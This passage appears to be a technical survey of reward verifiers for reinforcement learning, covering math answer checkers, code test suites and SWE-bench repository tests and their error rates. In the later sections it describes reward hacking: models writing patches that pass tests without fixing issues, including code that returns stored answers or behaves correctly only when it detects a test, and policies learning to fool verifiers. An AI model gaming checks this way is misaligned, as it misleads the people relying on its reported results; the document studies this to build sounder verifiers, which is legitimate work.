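The 93.0% partly reflects the mix of tests, since half of the tests run on default Math-Verify were whitespace and punctuation rewrites. It rejected almost the same share of these as of set rewrites, but there were far more of them (37.2% of 15,704, compared with 37.5% of 634). Xin also did not measure how often models write each form. The audit does show that some common failures would be easy to fix without difficult parsing work, by stripping stray spaces and a final full stop before comparing.

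### Rejections and missing verdicts

The sequence of checks accepted every equivalent rewrite it could parse. It returned no verdict on the rest, which included all 634 rewritten sets and all 2,062 unreduced fractions. Math-Verify always returned a verdict but wrongly rejected some equivalent rewrites.

If the training code converts a crash into a reward of 0, both failures have the same effect on the policy, but they need different repairs because one is in the parser and the other is in the extraction or comparison. Counting crashes as rejections also makes a checker look safer than it is, since a program that crashed on every input would have a false-positive rate of 0%. Xin therefore separately reports the share of inputs that received a verdict, a sensible practice for anyone testing a checker.

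### Why 10,001 passes for 10,000

The sequence of checks is also the source of the off-by-one false positive mentioned earlier. Its numeric step accepts an answer $a$ for a reference $b$ if

$$\frac{|a-b|}{|b|} \le 0.0001$$

For $b$ = 10,000 and $a$ = 10,001, the left side is 1/10,000, exactly the tolerance, so the wrong answer passes. For $b$ = 9,999 and $a$ = 10,000, the left side is slightly larger than the tolerance, so the answer fails. The permitted error grows with the reference, so if the correct answer is 1,000,000, the checker accepts every whole number from 999,900 to 1,000,100.

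Xin tested 1,287 answers that were off by one. The sequence switched from rejecting them to accepting them at exactly 10,000, as the formula predicts, while the other three configurations rejected them all. The overall false-positive rate of 16.0% is therefore the share of test answers past that threshold. On a dataset of counting problems, where answers are often large and off-by-one mistakes are common, the sequence could reward many wrong rollouts. Comparing whole numbers exactly, and using the tolerance only when the reference is a rounded decimal, would avoid this.

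### Error rates on real responses

Huang and colleagues measured how rule-based checkers perform on answers that models write. They sampled 1,000 questions from each of four mathematics datasets, generated responses, and had GPT-4o decide which matched the reference. GPT-4o's labels agreed closely with those of two human annotators on a sample of 1,000.

On responses from a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model, all three checkers had a precision of at least 0.99 in mathematics, meaning that at least 99% of the answers they accepted were correct. Their recall, the share of correct answers that they accepted, was lower. (The false-negative rate is one minus the recall.)

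| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | General science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| verl, mostly string matching | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Math-Verify | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.47 |

The paper's headline figure, that rules reject 14% of correct responses, matches the average for verl's simple checker. Math-Verify rejects an average of 7% in mathematics. In general science, even the best of the three checkers rejected 42% of correct answers, while precision stayed at 0.98 or above. The science questions come from WebInstruct-Verified, which also covers fields such as finance, and their answers are more varied and less structured than those in mathematics.

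Recall also fell as the model writing the responses got stronger. Huang and colleagues attribute this to hard questions that only strong models can solve and whose answers the rules tend to misjudge. A checker that works well at the start of training may therefore reject a larger share of correct answers as the policy improves.

Xu and colleagues looked only at rejected answers. They generated four responses to each of about 250,000 problems in Big-Math, a large mathematics dataset, and collected 226,000 that had a boxed answer but failed a rule-based checker called Prime Verifier. Two language models reviewed these responses and agreed that 87,000 (38.5%) were correct. The researchers read 200 of those and disagreed with the models on only one.

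This 38.5% is a share of the rejections, not a false-negative rate. If the checker accepted most of the other responses, it rejected roughly 10% of the correct ones, close to the 10.4% that Gupta and Joshi cite for a rule-based checker on MATH-500. The count of wrong rejections also depends on how strict the developer wants to be, since Xu and colleagues' list of equivalent answers includes rounded values, such as 85.71 for 600/7 and 1.3% for 1.27%.

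The most common cause was natural language in the reference or the response, followed by formatting and then notation. This differs from Xin's result because Xin tested rewrites of short mathematical answers, while Big-Math includes many questions with answers in words.

### Asking a model about the rejections

Rule-based checkers rarely accept a wrong answer, so Xu and colleagues kept the checker's acceptances and used a language model to review only its rejections. Their model, TinyV, has 1.5 billion parameters. It receives the question, the reference answer and the extracted answer, and outputs "True" or "False".

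Two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models were each trained with GRPO on 5,000 questions, once with Prime Verifier alone and once with TinyV added. Adding TinyV raised the average score on four benchmarks from 51.82% to 54.46% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 57.17% to 59.97% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and made training about 6% longer. A version of TinyV that reasoned before answering did about as well but nearly tripled the training time.

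Part of the benefit comes from groups of rollouts that would otherwise produce no policy update. Early in training, Prime Verifier found no correct rollout for 50% of the problems, compared with 35% according to the language-model labels. So for about 15% of the problems, GRPO made no update even though at least one rollout was right.

The gains are less general than the averages suggest. For Qwen2.5-7B, nearly all the improvement was on HardVerify-Math, a benchmark that Xu and colleagues built from questions on which Prime Verifier makes mistakes. The model's score there rose by 10 points, while its average on the other three benchmarks changed by about 0.2 points. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained about 1.6 points on those three. The training questions were also known to cause false negatives, so training on a dataset with simple numerical answers would probably produce smaller gains.

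Huang and colleagues got a similar result by following Math-Verify with a general 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. The trained policy's average over six mathematics benchmarks rose from 55.0 to 57.3, and training took 25.7% longer. In general science, with a specialized verifier as the second stage, the gain was 3.6 points, which is consistent with rule-based checkers having lower recall in that domain.

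One verifier can be much more accurate than another and still bring only a small gain when used as the reward. In *xVerify*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a family of models to decide whether a full response matches its reference. On their test set, a 3-billion-parameter version was right 97.27% of the time, compared with 65.91% for Math-Verify. But Gupta and Joshi report that using xVerify as the reward gained only 0.8 points over using Math-Verify.

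Much of the gap in accuracy comes from tasks for which Math-Verify was not designed, such as multiple-choice questions and sorting text into categories. On mathematics alone, the figures were 96.18% and 86.70%. A policy can also adapt to its checker. Gupta and Joshi report that policies learned to box their answers so that Math-Verify would accept them. Once the policy has learned the accepted format, a more flexible verifier has fewer errors left to correct. But not all false negatives go away like this. In Xu and colleagues' runs with Prime Verifier, false negatives averaged about 20% of rollouts throughout training.

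### Strict rules, looser rules or a second stage

Strict rules are a good default when answers are short numbers or expressions. Their errors are mostly false negatives, which a developer can easily reduce by specifying the answer format in the prompt and cleaning up spaces and punctuation. Running the checker on rewrites of the reference answers before training, as Xin did, is worthwhile because it needs no labels or GPU.

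Looser rules, such as allowing a wide numerical tolerance or ignoring units, recover some correct answers but are riskier because they also accept the same kind of wrong answer every time. Each new rule therefore needs to be tested on wrong answers as well as right ones.

A second-stage model makes more sense when answers contain words, units or scientific names. It can only turn rejections into acceptances, so it lowers the false-negative rate and raises the false-positive rate. Suppose that the rules accept no wrong answers and reject a share $n$ of correct ones. If the model recovers a share $a$ of those and accepts a share $f$ of wrong answers, Youden's J changes by

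$$\Delta J = an - f$$

With $n$ = 10%, $a$ = 60% and $f$ = 2%, J rises from 0.90 to 0.94. If the policy solves half of its problems, then in 1,000 rollouts the model rewards 30 more correct answers and 10 more wrong ones. If the policy solves only 5%, the model rewards 3 more correct answers and 19 more wrong ones, although J improves by the same amount. On hard problems, a second stage with even a small false-positive rate can reward more wrong answers than the correct ones it recovers.

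The second stage's false-positive rate is therefore the first figure to check, and Gupta and Joshi note that Xu and colleagues did not report it for TinyV. Li and colleagues found that specialized verifiers were generally more accurate than general models but missed more correct variants, while general models were more prone to false positives. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the policy learned to fool one specialized verifier. With xVerify as the second stage, however, the average reward it assigned stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training.

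## Writing unit tests: what a finite test suite misses

Many programs can solve the same problem, so a verifier for code has no single reference answer to match. Instead, it runs the policy's program on a list of inputs and compares each output with the expected one. The program usually has to pass every test to earn the reward, but it can do so and still fail on untested inputs.

### The chance of missing a bug

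Suppose that a program is wrong on a share $q$ of the possible inputs, and that a developer draws $k$ test inputs independently and at random. The probability that all of them miss the bug is

$$(1-q)^k$$

| Share of inputs that show the bug | 3 tests | 10 tests | 100 tests | 1,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 51% | 11% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1% | 97% | 90% | 37% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 99.7% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

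Three tests miss a bug that shows on 20% of inputs about half the time, but 14 tests catch it 95% of the time. Rare bugs need far more. If the bug shows on 0.1% of inputs, 100 tests still miss it 90% of the time, and a 95% chance of catching it takes about 3,000. (As a rule of thumb, the number needed is $3/q$.)

Programmers call such rare inputs corner cases. For example, a program that treats every fourth year as a leap year is right about 2000 but wrong about 1900 and 2100. It fails on three years in every 400, so a suite of 100 random years misses the bug 47% of the time. A test writer who knows the calendar rule needs only one test, the year 1900. The formula applies only to random inputs, but a good suite also includes inputs chosen because programs often fail on them.

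Some faults show only on large inputs. A program that tries every possible combination may be correct on ten numbers but take years on a million. Small tests will not reveal this, no matter how many there are.

Once the developer has chosen the tests, chance no longer affects the result. If no input in the suite exposes a wrong program's bug, the program will pass every time, producing a systematic false positive.

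### Eighty times more tests for HumanEval

Liu, Xia and colleagues were the first to measure how much weak tests had inflated language models' scores (*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, 2023). HumanEval has 164 short programming tasks, with an average of 9.6 tests each. Their tool, EvalPlus, raised the average to 764.1.

One HumanEval task asks for the common elements of two lists, sorted and without duplicates. ChatGPT's program sorted the elements but then converted them to a set, which in Python has no guaranteed order. Sets of small numbers often come out sorted anyway, and they did in HumanEval's own tests, so the program passed. When EvalPlus tested it with [6, 8, 1] as both lists, the result was out of order.

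EvalPlus first has ChatGPT read the reference solution and write some difficult test inputs. A program then makes many small changes to them, such as adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list. EvalPlus runs the reference solution to get the expected outputs, so nobody has to write them. But a mistake in that solution, like those already mentioned in HumanEval, can make the expected output of any test wrong.

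They retested 26 models using pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ programs passes. The largest drop in pass@k ranged from 19.3% to 28.9%, depending on $k$. The ranking also changed. Two open models, WizardCoder-CodeLlama and Phind-CodeLlama, scored no better than ChatGPT on the original tests but beat it on the larger suite.

Most of the 764 tests were redundant, since a reduced suite with an average of 16.1 tests was almost as effective. Liu and colleagues looked for a small set that would still exercise every branch of the reference solution. The set also had to catch the same artificial bugs (made, for example, by changing "<" to "≤") and the same wrong programs from other models as the full suite.

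A small test suite is useful in training because running code is slow. In *AceReason-Nemotron*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) needed about 552 seconds to check 1,024 programs, compared with 3.9 seconds for the same number of mathematics answers.

### How tests reject correct programs

CodeContests is a training set of 13,610 competition problems, and its builders made many of its tests by randomly changing existing ones. But competition problems usually restrict their inputs. For example, a program might have to order tasks so that each comes after the ones it depends on, with a guarantee that the input contains no circular dependencies. A random change can create a circular dependency, which leaves the problem with no answer, and a correct program may then crash or print something other than the expected output.

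*CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that only 67.1% of the tests in CodeContests were valid. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (Chambon, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) cites the same work as finding that the tests reject nearly all correct programs on more than 4,000 problems.

A test can also be too strict and reject a correct program. Fu, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *Klear-CodeTest* that about a quarter of the problems on Codeforces, a programming contest site, have several valid answers. An exact comparison accepts only one of them, so each of these problems needs its own checking program. Fu and colleagues had language models write checkers for 700 such problems and then review and repair them. They counted a checker as valid if its pass rate on 100 tests was above 95%, and only 426 of the checkers (61%) met that criterion. Chen and colleagues left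 out problems with several valid answers to avoid this difficulty.

Time limits cause a third kind of false negative, since a correct program can run too slowly on a busy machine. Fu and colleagues ran Python solutions to 8,234 problems through the same tests in two sandboxes, which are isolated environments for running untrusted code. Solutions to 6,851 problems passed in one sandbox and 7,058 in the other. Chambon and colleagues reran unchanged programs on machines also used for training. The programs' speed rankings against human solutions moved by an average of 41 percentage points, so the researchers ran tests on a separate cluster.

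Adding tests makes false positives less likely but false negatives more likely, because each test is another chance to reject a program. If each test has an independent 0.1% chance of wrongly rejecting a correct program, a suite of 100 rejects 9.5% of correct programs. In practice, these errors are less evenly spread, because an invalid test tends to reject most correct programs for its problem. This can make that problem useless for training without affecting the others.

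### Generating better tests and scoring the suite

Wang and colleagues used two language-model agents to replace the tests in CodeContests. The first writes a program that generates inputs, and about 20 commands that run it to produce cases from small to very large. It writes a program because a language model could not type out a graph with a million points itself. The second agent writes a program that checks each input against the problem's restrictions. When an input breaks one, the first agent gets an error message and revises its generator. The checking program must accept the sample inputs in the problem statement, which exposes many of its bugs but not restrictions that the second agent overlooked.

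*AutoCode* (2025) has a similar design. It checks the test inputs to reduce false negatives and generates them in varied ways to reduce false positives.

To score a suite, researchers run it on programs they already know are correct or wrong. The *true-positive rate* is the share of correct programs that pass, or one minus the false-negative rate. The *true-negative rate* is the share of wrong programs that fail, or one minus the false-positive rate. Youden's J is the sum of these two rates minus one. *CodeHacker* (2026) also reports the share of tests with valid inputs, which helps explain a low true-positive rate.

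Wang and colleagues tested their suite on 1.72 million contest submissions with known verdicts. It was more accurate than the original suite, mainly because it rejected fewer correct programs. When they applied the same minimum rates to both datasets, the new one had twice as many usable problems.

Fu and colleagues instead run two reference solutions on each generated input and keep the input only if the outputs match. This removes many invalid inputs and also inputs with several valid answers. On programs by three DeepSeek models, their tests had a true-positive rate of 91.4% and a true-negative rate of 87.8%, so J was 0.79. J was 0.73 for the generated tests in CodeContests and only 0.19 for the public tests, which contestants can see.

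The share of wrong programs that a suite caught depended heavily on which model had written them:

| Test suite | Programs by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Programs by DeepSeek-V3 | Programs by DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests, public tests | 64.9% | 47.9% | 28.7% |
| CodeContests, generated tests | 89.3% | 84.6% | 79.0% |
| Klear-CodeTest | 90.7% | 88.3% | 84.3% |

All three suites caught a smaller share of wrong programs from DeepSeek-R1, the strongest of the three models, than from the other two. This is probably because a stronger model makes fewer obvious mistakes, so a larger share of its bugs show only on rare inputs. A false-positive rate measured on a weak model's programs may therefore underestimate the rate for a policy that has improved during training.

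The labels behind these figures are imperfect. Fu and colleagues describe counting a program as correct if it passed all three suites, so a wrong program is labelled correct if all three miss its bugs. Under that definition, every suite's true-positive rate should be 100%, which is hard to reconcile with the rates they report. The differences between suites are more informative than the exact values.

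Training with the better tests brought a modest gain. Qwen3-4B scored 54.1% on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent competition problems, before training. It scored 57.3% after training with existing tests and 59.1% after training with Fu and colleagues' tests, with 16 tests per problem in both cases. But the team selected the 3,000 training problems separately for each run, so the tests were not the only difference.

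Tests can also target the mistakes that models tend to make. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) do this with RobustTests, a method they present in *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping*. A language model writes many faulty programs for a problem, and the method keeps those that pass some but not all of the existing tests. The model then looks for inputs on which the reference solution works and at least one faulty program fails. Finally, the method groups tests that catch the same faulty programs and picks a few from each group, so that the suite covers many kinds of mistake.

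They trained Qwen3-32B with about 40 tests per problem. Its LiveCodeBench score was 65.4 with Wang and colleagues' tests and 67.8 with the new ones. With the new tests but without the program that checks for valid inputs, the score was only 66.0. That program rejected about 30% of the generated tests, and a manual inspection found that about 10% of the tests it accepted were invalid.

To limit the damage from invalid tests, Zhang and colleagues gave partial credit. A program that passes every test gets a reward of 1.1, and one that passes only some gets up to 0.1, in proportion to the share passed. If an invalid test fails all eight rollouts in a group, an all-or-nothing reward gives the policy nothing to learn from. With partial credit, a rollout that passes 39 of 40 tests still has a higher advantage than one that passes five. Partial credit raised the score by 1.2 points without the validity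 check and by 0.6 with it, so it helped more when the tests were worse. It can also reward programs that are wrong, which is presumably why it is kept so small.

### Removing bad generated tests

When a new test fails a program that everyone believed to be correct, either the test or the program may be wrong. Chambon and colleagues faced this problem while adding tests to CodeContests. A language model wrote the input generators, and human solutions supplied the expected outputs. They then filtered the correctness tests in four steps:

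1. Drop a test if more than 20% of the known-correct programs time out on it. This step can remove at most a quarter of a problem's generated tests.
2. Drop a test if more than 40% of the correct programs crash or give a wrong output. This step can remove at most 30% of the tests that are left, starting with the worst.
3. Drop any "correct" program that fails the remaining tests, and any "incorrect" program that passes them.
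4. Drop the whole problem if fewer than five correct programs remain, if it has lost more than 25% of them, or if more than 5% of the original incorrect programs still pass.

The caps in the first two steps stop the filter from discarding most of a suite to save a problem. If the correct programs still fail many of the tests, the last step removes the problem without deciding whether the programs or the tests are wrong.

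Before filtering, the new tests reduced the mean false-positive rate on 257 problems from 8.27% to 2.11%, and the number of problems with a rate above 5% from 81 to 27. But they also reduced the share of correct programs that passed from 99.99% to 89.98%. On those labels, J (the pass rate for correct programs minus the false-positive rate) fell from 0.92 to 0.88, so the unfiltered suite was slightly worse overall than the original.

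Some of that loss was an improvement. On one problem, 7% of the "correct" programs failed the new tests, and a manual check found bugs in them. On another, 33% of the wrong programs had passed the original tests but none passed the new ones, and only three "correct" programs failed. On a third, the inputs were so large that only 12% of the correct programs passed. An average over all problems hides these differences, so it helps to read a few failures by hand before setting the thresholds.

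The filter can't help when the language model fails to produce any usable tests. That happened on 10 problems in a sample of 50, and on four of those the original tests accepted between 12% and 61% of the wrong programs. Strict filtering can also bias the dataset towards easy problems. If the filter removes every problem with disputed programs, most of the remaining problems are ones whose original tests were already good enough.

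Chambon and colleagues trained three models on the same problems, once with the old tests and once with the added correctness tests. On held-out problems from the same dataset, scored with the stricter tests, Qwen 2.5 7B reached 46.7% with the added tests, compared with 43.5% with the old ones. The two 32-billion-parameter models gained 1.6 and 1.7 points. But on LiveCodeBench, all three scored 1.1 to 2.0 points lower with the added tests. The gains may reflect a better fit to that dataset and its tests more than a general improvement at programming.

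### A controlled comparison of weak and strong tests

In most of these experiments, something other than the tests changed too, or the team ran each condition only once or a few times. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, designed a cleaner comparison and preregistered it, fixing the main hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data.

Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 250 tasks from MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises. Half of the runs used MBPP's original tests as the reward, an average of 3.1 per task. The other half used only the extra tests from MBPP+, the EvalPlus extension, an average of 105.4 per task. The setup was otherwise the same, with 400 training steps, groups of eight and five random seeds for each condition.

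The weaker original tests mostly made the training reward misleading. Models trained on them earned 8.37 percentage points more reward than models trained with the extra tests, but were only 0.20 points worse on 292 held-out tasks, which were always scored with the extra tests. The 90% interval for this gap runs from −0.42 to 0.74 points, well below the 1.5 points that Zhang had set in advance as the largest acceptable loss. Both groups improved on the starting model by 2.3 to 2.9 points on held-out MBPP tasks, so the gap isn't small just because neither group learned anything.

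Zhang then examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that had passed the original tests and failed the extra ones. Only an estimated 47.6% were actually wrong, with a 95% interval of 36% to 61%. The rest failed mainly because of problems with the extra tests or how they were run. Some tests rejected correct code, some had invalid inputs, and others expected a particular convention or hit a resource limit. The estimate started at 69% and fell as a human reviewer worked through the disputed cases. Part of the 8.37-point gap therefore comes from the extra tests' own false negatives.

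Two other small models gave similar results. Of these programs, 45% of those from DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B and 63% of those from Llama-3.2-1B were really wrong, though Zhang checked the Llama programs less thoroughly.

Rewarding many wrong programs did little damage, partly because correct programs and false positives in the same group get the same advantage, so the correct ones become more likely too. The whole reward goes to wrong code only when every rewarded program is a false positive, which happened in 11.9% of the groups with at least one passing program.

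The policy also didn't learn to produce more false positives, which made up 14.5% of rewarded rollouts in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. The untrained models already produced most of the same wrong outputs. On the task with the most persistent error, all 55 wrong programs were different, so the policy had not converged on a single exploit. Zhang later trained the DeepSeek and Llama models for 800 steps and again found no increase, although the Llama test was too weak to rule out a moderate one.

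The one sign of harm was that, on held-out tasks with weak original tests, the Qwen models trained on those kinds of tests did 1.6 points worse. This may be chance, because the DeepSeek models trained on the original tests did 1.4 points better.

### Why other experiments found more harm

Chen and colleagues reached a different conclusion when they trained their AceReason-Nemotron models on competition problems. When they added problems with weak tests, including some from the training set of another model, DeepCoder, accuracy on held-out problems dropped suddenly midway through training. In a second experiment, accuracy stopped improving early when they added problems whose tests they could not verify or whose official solution failed the tests.

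They suggest that the policy learned from weak tests to ignore corner cases or to write brute-force programs that are too slow. With wrong tests, they suspect the policy stopped using correct algorithms after getting no reward for them, and then no longer had them for similar held-out problems. They did not test either explanation, and they give training curves for both experiments but no exact figures or repeated runs. Adding problems also changed the training data, so the tests may not be the only cause.

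Zhang's evidence is stronger but covers a narrower case. The AceReason models have 7 or 14 billion parameters and can write tens of thousands of tokens per response, while Zhang's have at most 1.5 billion and stop at 640 tokens. Chen and colleagues also continued training until the policy stopped improving, so an error had more time to spread.

The type of problem may matter most. On a competition problem, brute force is often much easier to write than the efficient algorithm, and both can pass a suite with only small inputs. A policy can use brute force on thousands of problems, so rewarding it on one problem can encourage it on others. The wrong programs in Zhang's runs had less in common, so learning one mistake would not have helped with the next task. If this is right, a few missed corner cases are less dangerous than a gap that recurs throughout the dataset, such as a lack of large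 inputs. Repeating Zhang's experiment on competition problems with a larger model would test this explanation.

The two kinds of error also need separate experiments. Zhang's original tests were mostly too lenient, so the result doesn't show that invalid tests are harmless. Experiments that flip test verdicts at random don't show this either, because an invalid test causes systematic errors.

### Finding weak suites before training

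Zhang also found a low-compute way to predict where false positives will occur. Before training, the starting model writes 16 programs for each task. A task's *leakiness* is the share of programs that fail the extra tests among those that pass the original ones. If 10 of the 16 pass the original tests and 4 of those fail the extra tests, the leakiness is 40%.

This score closely tracked the share of rewarded rollouts that were false positives during training (rank correlation 0.80, where 1 means an identical order). On the 77 training tasks with some measured leakiness, 45.9% of rewarded rollouts were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the other 173. The correlation was 0.81 for DeepSeek-Coder and 0.70 for Llama.

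The false positives were so concentrated that fixing the 18 worst suites would remove about half of them. Sometimes the extra tests need fixing instead, so someone should read the disputed programs before changing anything.

A leakiness score of zero is weak evidence on a hard task, because if only one of the 16 programs passes the original tests, the score is based on a single observation. On one such task in each model family, more than half of the rewarded rollouts were false positives even though the measured leakiness was zero. Zhang found another 74 leaky tasks by applying both suites to the programs written during training, so the audit is worth repeating as the run goes on. The audit also requires a second, stronger suite, which a developer would first have to generate and filter for most datasets.

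## Testing changes to whole repositories

Programmers spend much of their time changing code that already exists. To train models for this work, developers take tasks from the history of real projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report problems with it. The verifier again runs tests, but programmers wrote most of these tests to check a particular fix.

### From an issue to a reward

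A task begins with an *issue*, a bug report or feature request that the project has since resolved. The policy receives the issue and the repository (the project's whole codebase) as it was before the fix. It submits a *patch*, a set of edits to the code. The project's own fix is the *reference patch*.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the two sets of tests that the verifier runs after applying the submitted patch. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and must now pass, which is evidence that the patch resolves the issue. Tests in the second set pass on the old code and must still pass, which is evidence that the patch hasn't broken anything else. The policy is not shown either set, and it gets no reward if any test fails.

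SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark with tasks from 12 Python projects, made this format standard. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, with three engineers reviewing each task, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. SWE-Bench Pro later added 731 public tasks with larger changes and several programming languages. Training sets such as SWE-smith and R2E-Gym work in much the same way.

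The second set of tests can leave out some of the repository's existing tests. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) found that SWE-bench ignored test files that the original fix did not modify, so a patch could break behavior that only those files test and still pass.

### Tests written for one fix

A programmer who writes tests for a fix already knows what the fix looks like. The tests cover the parts the programmer thought worth checking, and they use whatever names the fix introduced. That is enough for reviewing one change, but when the tests serve as a verifier, they are used to grade every patch a policy might write.

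*Probe to Generate* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Django, a framework for building websites. One Django function rewrites special characters so that a browser won't treat them as code, and the task is to change the form of its output. A second function, which turns web addresses into links, reads that output and has to change too. The reference patch changes both functions, but the tests check only the first, so an agent called Trae passed after changing only that one.

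To find more gaps like this, Li and colleagues slightly changed the behavior of the reference patches and ran the existing tests on the results. At least one altered patch passed on 77% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Some of those changes may not matter, since an issue leaves many details open. The team obtained usable new tests for 211 of the 500 tasks, and adding them lowered the success rates of ten leading agents by 4.2% to 9.0%.

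The same kind of test can also reject a valid patch. In one task, the patch must make Pylint, a tool that analyzes Python code, show type hints in its diagrams. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the reference patch introduces but the issue never mentions. A correct patch that gives the function a different name fails before any test can run.

In training, tests that require an unstated name could reward a lucky guess. If all eight rollouts in a group solve the issue but only one happens to use the expected name, GRPO reinforces that one and makes the other seven valid patches less likely. A policy that was trained on the project's later code is more likely to guess right. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, on a Django task whose tests require an unstated parameter, recalled in its reasoning roughly which release had introduced that parameter.

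Other tests check work that the issue doesn't describe. One change to SymPy, the algebra program, fixed three problems with one function, but the task describes only one of them. A correct fix for that problem alone fails the tests for the other two.

### How many tasks accept a wrong patch

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measures the first kind of error by asking language models to write patches that pass the tests without solving the issue. The latest version, from November 2026, covers 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. For each task, the model saw the issue, the tests that must go from failing to passing, and the first 30 lines of the reference patch. It then proposed up to three patches.

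Rajan ran these patches through the benchmark's tests and compared each passing patch with the reference. If the changed lines differed, another model wrote a script that called the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs, and the script ran on both patches. A task counts as *hackable* if a passing patch gives a different result from the reference on at least one input.

| Attacking model | Tasks with any passing patch | Hackable tasks | Hackable on an input that the issue describes |
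|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 of 49 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, average of three runs | 31 to 33 of 49 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 without the reference, average of three runs | 22 to 28 of 49 | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The rate more than doubled with a stronger attacker, so it depends on both the tests and the attacker. Some of the wrong patches handled only the values in the tests, some returned a stored answer, and some behaved correctly only when they detected that a test was running.

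The comparison with the reference matters because a model told to cheat sometimes fixes the bug instead. Sonnet 4 passed 14 tasks, three of them only with the real fix, and counting those three as exploits would have raised the rate from 22.4% to 28.6%. When Rajan hid the reference from Sonnet 5.5, 31% of its passing "exploits" were the reference patch, compared with 4% when it could see the patch it had to avoid. For a small bug, the shortest patch that passes is often the correct one. The model may also have memorized the fix.

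However, a patch can differ from the reference without being wrong, because the reference also contains arbitrary choices. The comparison follows PatchDiff, a method from *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that reviewers could confirm errors in only 28.6% of the differing patches they examined with PatchDiff. The last column of the table therefore gives a stricter count. A person also read the 18 differing patches from Sonnet 4 and found clear hacks on eight tasks (16.3%).

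The sample covers only two projects, Django and the astronomy library Astropy. The attackers were also told to cheat and could see the tests, unlike a normal policy. The rates therefore show what the tests would let through, but don't predict how often training will reward a wrong patch.

Public leaderboards provide only limited support for such an audit. Across 134 submissions, the pass rate was 28.6 percentage points higher on tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could hack than on other tasks of similar difficulty. But Rajan found nearly the same gap (27.1 points) for all the tasks on which Sonnet 5.5 could pass the tests in any way, including with the real fix. Most of the gap therefore reflects how easy the tasks are to pass, though weak tests seem to have a modest effect.

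### Wrong patches that earned a reward

Rajan also examined patches that developers had already used for training. SWE-smith's release includes 5,016 recorded attempts used to fine-tune SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding model. SWE-smith's developers kept each attempt because its patch passed the tests, so test results determined which attempts the model was trained to imitate.

The audit compared 873 of these patches, one per task, with the reference. Of these, 169 (19.4%) gave a different result on an input that the issue describes. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed those 169 and judged 60 (6.9% of the 873) to be wrong fixes. It judged 91 harmless, for example because they differed only in formatting, and was unsure about 18.

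Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed the same cases without seeing the first verdicts. It agreed on 56 of the 60 and marked another 32 as wrong, so the rate could be between 6.4% and 10.5%. In R2E-Gym's training data, the first reviewer judged 26 of 485 patches (5.4%) to be wrong, and the second confirmed 25. All the reviewers were models from one company, and no person labelled any cases.

These figures are shares of rewarded patches, not false-positive rates, because nobody counted the wrong patches that the tests rejected. They also exclude patches identical to the reference, about 7% of those that Rajan extracted from SWE-smith. The wrong fixes included a login service without its security checks and a component that loaded only 400 of its 589 parts.

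In a third training set, NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces, Rajan confirmed 9 wrong fixes among 384 rewarded patches (2.3%). Two of the nine came from tasks whose tests check only parts of the original change unrelated to the issue, so a patch that ignores the issue can get full reward.

Yao and colleagues report much higher rates. They had a model compare each passing patch with the task's requirements and write new tests for anything the patch seemed to miss. On SWE-bench Verified, 7.6% of passing patches failed the new tests, and on SWE-Bench Pro, 29.2% did. The figure was 43.5% on DeepSWE, which was given new tests specifically to avoid weak ones. But when Rajan checked 1,344 passing DeepSWE patches, only 12 (0.9%) were confirmed as wrong.

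The two audits covered different models and patches, but most of the gap between their results seems to come from the final review, which determines how much disagreement with the reference counts as an error. In Rajan's sample, 542 patches (40%) differed from the reference on a stated requirement, close to the other audit's 43.5%. Two model reviewers agreed that 47 of those were wrong, and a stricter review confirmed 12, called 20 harmless and left 15 undecided. Having programmers label a sample would help to settle which differences are errors.

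For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation group METR had four maintainers of three projects review 296 patches by AI agents. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, even after an adjustment for inconsistent reviewing (they accepted only 68% of the human patches that their projects had already adopted). Some rejections were for broken functionality, but others were for poor style, which the tests aren't meant to check.

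### How many tasks reject a valid patch

OpenAI audited 138 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4%:

- On 35.5%, the tests required particular implementation details, as with Pylint.
- On 18.8%, the tests checked features that the issue didn't mention, as with SymPy.
- The other 5.1% had various other problems.

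This rate applies only to the sampled tasks, which a strong model had repeatedly failed, and repeated failure is a good sign of an unfair test. Even if every task outside the sample were sound, about 16% of the 500 would be flawed. METR's maintainers also reviewed some failed patches for 27 issues and found that the tests had rejected a valid patch on only one. Their sample did not single out tasks that strong models kept failing.

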